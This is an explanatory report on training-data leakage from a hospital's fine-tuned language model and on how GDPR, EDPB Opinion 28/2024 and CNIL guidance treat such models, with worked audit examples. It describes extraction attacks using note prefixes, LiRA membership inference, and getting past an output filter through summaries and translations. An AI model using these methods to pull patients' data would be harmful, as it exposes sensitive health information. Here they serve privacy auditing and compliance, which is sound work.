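Private training also costs accuracy on rare cases, and some of that cost may be unavoidable. Feldman's argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) starts from the observation that many datasets have a long tail of rare types. He defines how far a learner memorizes the label y of a record x as

Pr[model predicts y for x, trained with the record] − Pr[model predicts y for x, trained without it]

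Suppose 5,000 rare conditions each affect one patient in 100,000, and a hospital has notes on 100,000 patients. About 1,840 of these conditions will appear in exactly one patient's notes. Together they will affect about 1.8% of future patients. A learner that ignores single examples will probably misclassify most of those patients. But a learner can't memorize only the useful examples, because one genuine case of a rare disease may look just like an ordinary case with the wrong label.

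Differential privacy also limits memorization scores. In the earlier example with ε = 1, Halvorsen's note could raise the chance of a correct completion from 10% to at most 27%, so her memorization score couldn't exceed 0.17. For some statistical tasks, privacy and accuracy provably conflict. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) explains that if a membership attack works against every algorithm that reaches a certain accuracy, no differentially private algorithm can reach that accuracy.

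Feldman's theory has some experimental support. According to Li and colleagues, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models to compute memorization scores for a standard set of photographs, and atypical images scored highest. But high scores alone don't show that memorization is useful. *SoK* (2023) notes that models also memorize mislabeled and low-quality examples that don't help with any test case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

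The argument is also weaker than it may seem for a letter-drafting tool. It concerns the label of a rare case, such as which disease goes with an unusual set of symptoms. The tool does not need to memorize that the patient was Ines Halvorsen, so the argument does not justify leaving names in the training file.

### What to expect after each change

After adopting any measure that changes training, the hospital should repeat its leakage tests, its tests on altered inputs and its accuracy checks for small groups. If outsiders can contribute records, it should also test with planted ones. The table shows where to expect problems. "Unclear" means the evidence here doesn't settle the question.

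| Measure | Privacy of training records | Resistance to altered inputs | Resistance to planted records | Accuracy on rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Usually harms | Helps | Unclear | Unclear |
| DP-SGD | Helps, even if others plant records | Often harms | Helps against a few | Usually harms |
| Moderate limit on each record's loss | Helps a little | Unclear | Reduces the extra leakage they cause | Unclear |
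| Robust statistics, such as a median, without noise | No guarantee | Unchanged | Helps | May harm |
| Encrypted joint training | Protects the files, leaves the model's leakage unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Deleting unusual records | Helps those people, may expose others | Unclear | Helps if it catches them | Harms |

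## Judging whether the legal requirements are met

EU law sets no maximum for the extraction rate or ε. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead uses standards such as "appropriate" and "reasonably likely". The hospital has to use its test results to argue that it meets these standards, and it should record its reasoning because a regulator or court may check it years later.

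The GDPR plainly covers the training file, the doctors' prompts and the finished letters, but lawyers disagree about the trained model. If its parameters contain personal data, storing the model file, backing it up or giving it to another hospital counts as processing that data. If they don't, Ines Halvorsen can't demand that anyone change the model.

### The duties a leak touches

The hospital decides why and how it uses its patients' data, which makes it the "controller", the party with most of the duties. Article 32 requires it to secure the data in proportion to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and to test its safeguards regularly. Article 25 adds data protection by design, which means choosing protective measures while planning the system as well as when running it. A hospital that added an output filter a week before release would have to explain why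 it hadn't removed duplicates or considered DP-SGD before training. Article 5(2) makes the hospital responsible for demonstrating all this, which is hard to do with an audit that nobody wrote up.

A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads, by accident or unlawfully, to the loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data. It can happen without an attacker. If a doctor finds Halvorsen's diagnosis in a sample letter and deletes it, the risk to her is probably low and the hospital may only have to record the incident. If the letter goes out to another patient, the hospital must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless it can show that a risk is unlikely. It must also tell Halvorsen if the risk to her is high, which it may well be when a stranger has her diagnosis.

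Article 17 lets people demand erasure, for example of data that the controller no longer needs or has processed unlawfully. An exception applies when the law requires the controller to keep the data, as it usually does for hospitals' medical records. That requirement doesn't cover the copy of Halvorsen's note in a training file, so the hospital may have to delete that copy while keeping the original.

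Fines for failures of security, design or notification can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For violations of the basic principles or of people's rights, the limits are €20 million and 4%. Each country decides whether its public bodies, including public hospitals, can be fined.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities agree common positions, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that it does not. A model designed to provide personal data from its training set, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate her voice, can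 never be anonymous. For any other model, the authority has to decide case by case whether it is anonymous.

A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

1. Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or not.

The EDPB says that each likelihood must be "insignificant" for any data subject (a person the data is about). An authority has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This includes people who were never supposed to have the model, such as a thief. The authority looks at the cost, the time, the available technology and any extra information that would help identify people. A tool that only employees can use may need less testing than a model on a public website.

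Because the legal test refers to "any data subject", a tester who reports only the average extraction rate hasn't shown whether it is met. That average can be tiny even when the model reveals one patient's note in nearly every attempt.

As evidence, the EDPB suggests that authorities examine how the developer chose its sources, what it removed before training, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and what measures it applied to outputs. It also suggests examining the ratio of training data to parameters and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. The attacks to test include membership inference, regurgitation of training text, and model inversion. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. Smith and colleagues illustrated this limit by adapting an inversion attack to a leading defense.

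If an authority can't confirm from the documents that a developer's measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken the accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted any data. When an authority finds that training was unlawful, it can order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a remedy to consider before ordering either.

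The hospital has to check the origins of the pre-trained model it started from, even though it didn't build that model. If the model retains personal data, the authority will ask whether the hospital checked where the training data came from and whether any regulator or court had found that the developer broke the law. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat that declaration as conclusive.

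### The Hamburg view

Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner reached a different conclusion in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). The paper argued that a language model stores fragments of words and mathematical relations between them, none of which is information about a particular person, so storing a model is not processing personal data. On this view, training on personal data must still be lawful, as must any output that contains it.

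| Situation | EDPB | Hamburg paper |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital stores or shares the model file | Processing of personal data, unless the model passes the test | Not processing of personal data |
| Halvorsen demands erasure | The demand may reach the model, for example through retraining | The demand reaches inputs and outputs, but not the model |
| The training was unlawful | This may make later use unlawful too, if the model retains personal data | This doesn't make later use unlawful |
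| The tool prints her diagnosis | The GDPR applies | The GDPR applies |

The option in the third column is attractive for a hospital that can't afford to retrain its model. If Halvorsen's rights cover only the model's output, a reliable filter might satisfy them.

The Hamburg argument has some merit. Most people whose names occur once in a web crawl probably leave nothing in the model that anyone could extract, and a model can print a true statement about someone without having memorized it. But these points don't show that a model never contains personal data. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of a novel from one commercial model, and it is hard to describe that text as absent from the parameters. Names can be stored in unreadable form, as they are in encrypted files. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection.

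Neither document is a court judgment, but if a national authority doesn't follow a Board opinion of this kind, another authority or the European Commission can ask the Board for a binding decision. A hospital in Hamburg would therefore be unwise to rely on the 2024 paper alone.

### Song lyrics in the parameters

A German court has considered a similar question in copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favor. It held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that both the memorization and the copies in ChatGPT's answers counted as reproduction. EU copyright law covers reproduction in any form, so the court held that this was true even though the text existed only as probabilities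 spread over the parameters. The ruling was open to appeal. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures because it didn't store them.

The Munich ruling is in tension with the Hamburg paper, since a model that contains a song could presumably contain a discharge note. But the ruling doesn't settle the GDPR question. A copyright court compares the output with a known text and decides whether the work is recognizable. It doesn't need to consider whether anyone could identify a person, or how much effort that would take. Lyrics are also long enough to rule out coincidence, so the court didn't need a comparison with matched controls, but an authority assessing a short private fact would.

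### The French procedure

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, gives the most practical instructions. Its guidance, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), turns the Board's test into a series of steps. Anyone who trains a model on personal data must analyze the model's status under the GDPR and keep the analysis.

The first step is to look for signs that the model may have memorized something. They include:

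- names, exact birth dates or faces in the training data
- rare cases and duplicates
- many parameters for the amount of data
- overfitting, or training without differential privacy
- personal data in the fine-tuning file
- a tool that generates text resembling its training data
- published attacks that worked on similar models

One sign may be enough to make an attack test necessary. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer from pollution, medical history and habits, and a few patients come from thinly populated areas. Those rare records alone make the test necessary. Having none of the signs doesn't prove that a model is safe.

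In most cases the developer then has to attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. The CNIL describes a hospital much like Halvorsen's, which fine-tunes a language model on coded medical reports so that it can help write new ones. Simple prompts extract personal data from the pre-training text but none from the medical reports. The hospital may stop there, which saves work, but it must then treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract and adopt safeguards suited to that risk. Or it may go on to harder attacks and measure the risk to the reports separately.

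Even if a model fails the test, use of a larger system that contains it may fall outside the GDPR if users can't reach the model itself, and access limits and output filters make extraction very unlikely. The CNIL requires attack tests in every such case, and recommends that the supplier share enough documentation for customers to verify that the GDPR doesn't apply. Contracts that forbid misuse can supplement technical measures but not replace them.

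#### PANAME

Smaller organizations may not be able to run these attacks, because most of the available code was written for research papers. In June 2025 the French authorities started the Privacy Auditing of AI Models (PANAME) project to address this. According to the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the project was planned to last 18 months and produce a software library, at least partly open source, for testing how much a model reveals about its training data. PEReN, a state center for digital regulation, is the main developer. The national cybersecurity agency and a research program led by the computer science institute Inria are also partners.

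In early 2026 the partners looked for companies and public bodies in the EU to try the library on their own models, without pay. According to the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), they planned to start with a workshop on 13 April and publish the library later in the year. The application form is a useful checklist, because applicants state on it what access the tests would have (final answers only, or also internal values such as the loss and gradients) and whether they could supply shadow models. LiRA needs both the loss and the shadow models, so a hospital that can offer neither will get a weaker audit.

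The CNIL also points out that an attack that extracts patients' notes can itself be processing of personal data. Participants in the PANAME trial need a legal basis for the tests, a secure place to run them and restricted access to the results, and they may not use the results to make decisions about individuals. Their tests can count as scientific research, which makes them easier to justify. A hospital that runs the same attack on its own would have to find its own justification, although its duty to test its security seems a good start.

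### One clinic's model, question by question

Suppose the hospital's hepatitis clinic fine-tunes a letter-drafting model on 10,000 notes from 2,000 patients. The clinic replaces the patients' names with codes and keeps the key. Only staff can use the model.

The training data was personal because the clinic can use its key to look up who each code belongs to. The model's purpose is to draft letters from the note in the prompt, not to answer questions about patients in the training file, so the model isn't ruled out from the start, unlike the voice-imitating model.

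For the extraction test, the tester then gives the model the first 50 tokens of each note. She counts a note as extractable if 3,000 attempts would have at least a 95% chance of producing the next 50. Twelve notes from nine patients are extractable, and none of the 999 notes that the clinic had withheld are. The extraction rate is 0.12%, but for each of those nine patients, 3,000 attempts would have at least a 95% chance of reproducing part of a note.

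The clinic could object that nobody is reasonably likely to do this, because it requires the opening of a note. A stranger wouldn't have that, but a former employee might, or a relative with an old letter. Replacing names with codes gives little protection against someone who knows whose note they are completing. Cost would be a weaker objection, since 3,000 requests at a tenth of a cent each cost €3. For these nine patients the likelihood is not insignificant, so the model isn't anonymous.

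#### The audit

The clinic removes pasted passages from the file, trains for fewer passes and tests again. No note can now be extracted, but a LiRA audit still identifies 400 of the 10,000 training notes (4%) as training data. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it would wrongly flag only about ten of 10,000 notes that were not used in training.

If a model was trained on a hepatitis clinic's notes, showing that a patient's note was in the training data reveals the diagnosis. Someone who already has the exact note learns nothing new from this. But someone with a version that leaves out the diagnosis, such as a referral letter, could learn it, so the clinic should repeat the audit with versions like that. Hiding the token probabilities that LiRA needs helps against ordinary users, but the EDPB also requires an assessment of direct access to the model, and someone who copied the model file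 would have all the probabilities.

The clinic's best answer would be to retrain with differential privacy applied per patient. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who starts from even odds can be right about a patient at most 73.1% of the time, whatever method he uses. If a one-run audit finds only that ε is at least 0.2, the clinic has a proof of the worst case and no evidence that its program exceeds that bound. Neither the Board's opinion nor the French guidance defines "insignificant" with a number. The clinic would have a serious argument that its risk qualifies, especially for extraction, but it couldn't be sure of winning.

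#### The filter

Suppose instead that the clinic keeps its first model and adds an output filter. The filter blocks all 12 notes when the model repeats them word for word, but three diagnoses get through when the tester asks for summaries and translations. The filter doesn't prevent direct access to the model, so the result for the first half of the Board's test is unchanged. Because of the three diagnoses, the model fails the second half too, and the clinic can't use the French route for systems.

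If the clinic fixed the filter and the attacks then failed, using the tool might no longer count as processing the training data. But every prompt contains a real patient's note, so the GDPR would still apply to the tool's daily use, including its rules on security and breach notification. The clinic would also still hold a model file that isn't anonymous. Anonymity matters most to an organization that wants to publish its model or give it to others.

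### Personal data for one holder but not another

If the clinic wants to give its coded notes to someone else, a 2025 ruling is relevant to whether the notes are still personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

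In *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. Whether it is personal data for a recipient depends on whether the recipient has means that it is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which had sent coded data to Deloitte, could identify the people concerned. Its duty to inform them about recipients depended on whether it could identify them when it collected the data, not on whether Deloitte could.

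The Board takes a similar approach in its draft Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymization, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The same data may be personal for a controller and its processors (the companies that handle data on its behalf) but not for an independent recipient who can't identify anyone.

This means an AI company that fine-tunes a model under the hospital's instructions is still handling personal data, even if it sees codes instead of patients' names. An independent laboratory might not be handling personal data, but the hospital would have to tell patients about the laboratory either way. A note like the ferry pilot's could still be personal data for the laboratory, even with a code in place of her name.

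The ruling may also affect models. In Opinion 28/2024, issued nine months before the ruling, the EDPB counts the means of identification available to the controller "or another person". A hospital could now argue that its model is personal data when the hospital holds it, but not when a laboratory with no way to identify patients does. This argument is much stronger if the training notes contained codes instead of names than if the model can print full names. It fails once the model is on a public website, where somebody is likely to recognize a patient such as the ferry pilot.

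### What the Council wants to change

The GDPR may change. The European Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws, proposes a new Article 88c on AI and a more relative definition of personal data, which Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* describes as "entity-specific". The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the European Parliament still has to adopt its own position before the two can negotiate, so the hospital's current duties are unchanged.

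Published accounts of the Council's position contradict each other. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which draws on the campaign group noyb, reports that the member states want to narrow the definition of personal data. Lewis Silkin and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) both say that the definition stays as it is. All three may be describing the same change. The Council would keep the definition but add an Article 25a, which Lewis Silkin says would clarify when coded data counts as personal, in line with *EDPS v SRB*. Anyone who thinks the ruling already says this will see the article as a clarification, but it will look like a loophole to those who fear that companies will declare their own data anonymous.

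The disagreement over AI is sharper and concerns "legitimate interest", one of the six grounds on which the GDPR allows processing of personal data. A company that relies on this ground must name a specific interest and show that the processing is necessary and that people's rights don't outweigh that interest. noyb's *AI* (2026) claims that under the Council's text, now numbered Article 88 bis, processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* (2026) instead reports that under that text, developing or running an AI system is not in itself a legitimate interest, and companies would still have to justify each use.

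The European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), a legal analysis of the earlier draft of 2 October, helps explain how both readings arose. It found that the draft kept the three-part test, but it raises a subtler objection than noyb's. If lawmakers declare in advance that a whole technology can serve a legitimate interest, this may influence the rest of the assessment, which is supposed to depend on the case. It also notes that the draft's most useful clarification was in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but isn't itself a rule. The claim of automatic lawfulness therefore looks overstated, at least as a description of the draft, but the concern about the draft's practical effect is reasonable. For anyone who wants to rely on Article 88 bis, the text to read is Council document 14756/26, including the article's recitals.

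A legitimate interest wouldn't be enough for the hospital, because health data also needs one of the special conditions in Article 9. The Council's text would add a condition for AI, but the 2 October draft limited it to "residual" sensitive data and excluded data that people give a system while using it. The condition seems meant for developers who find some medical details left in a large collection, not for a clinic that deliberately trains on hepatitis notes.

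The hospital would first notice the change to breach notification. Lewis Silkin reports that controllers would have to notify the authority only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of the current 72. The hospital would no longer have to report lower-risk leaks, so the authority would know less about how often tools like the hospital's fail.

### From a leak to a penalty: Lee Luda

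An early chatbot leak that ended in a penalty happened in South Korea. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Users noticed what looked like real people's names and addresses in its replies, and the company withdrew it within weeks.

The country's Personal Information Protection Commission announced its decision on 28 April 2021. Scatter Lab had two other apps that analysed private KakaoTalk conversations uploaded by users. It had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 of these users, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The chatbot picked its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so at least some of the exposed details could have come straight from stored text. An extraction test on the model's parameters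 could have found nothing even while the chatbot was still quoting people's messages.

The Commission's main finding was that users had not consented to having their conversations used to build a chatbot merely by logging in to apps whose privacy policies mentioned the development of new services. It also found that the company had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, and had posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with 22 first names still in them. The penalties totaled 103.3 million won, or roughly $93,000.

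That is a small sum for 600,000 people's private messages. Little of the case depended on the leak. If the chatbot had never printed a name, the Commission would have had less reason to investigate, but using the messages without consent would still have been unlawful.

### Leaks without a violation, and violations without a leak

The reverse can happen under the GDPR, because it requires appropriate security measures, not a guaranteed result. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency that a disclosure to outsiders doesn't by itself prove that the agency's safeguards were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were adequate. The CNIL applies the same reasoning to models. A developer that tested its model properly and kept the records may not be liable if an unforeseeable new attack later extracts personal data, provided it then responds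 correctly. It must stop the leak, check whether anyone exploited it and, where necessary, notify the authority and the patients. In serious cases, the CNIL may also require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

The hospital should therefore date its test reports and state which attacks were known at the time. It should also repeat the tests, because an analysis that was sound in 2026 won't justify ignoring a well-known attack in 2028.

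A model that leaks nothing can still be unlawful for reasons that leakage tests don't measure. The hospital might have had no valid ground for using the notes, kept them too long or failed to tell patients about the AI company. Even training with ε = 0.1 per patient wouldn't correct any of these failures. The EDPB accepts that unlawful training doesn't make a model's later operation unlawful if the model is anonymous. The authority can still penalize the training, and Halvorsen can still object that nobody had the right to use her note.
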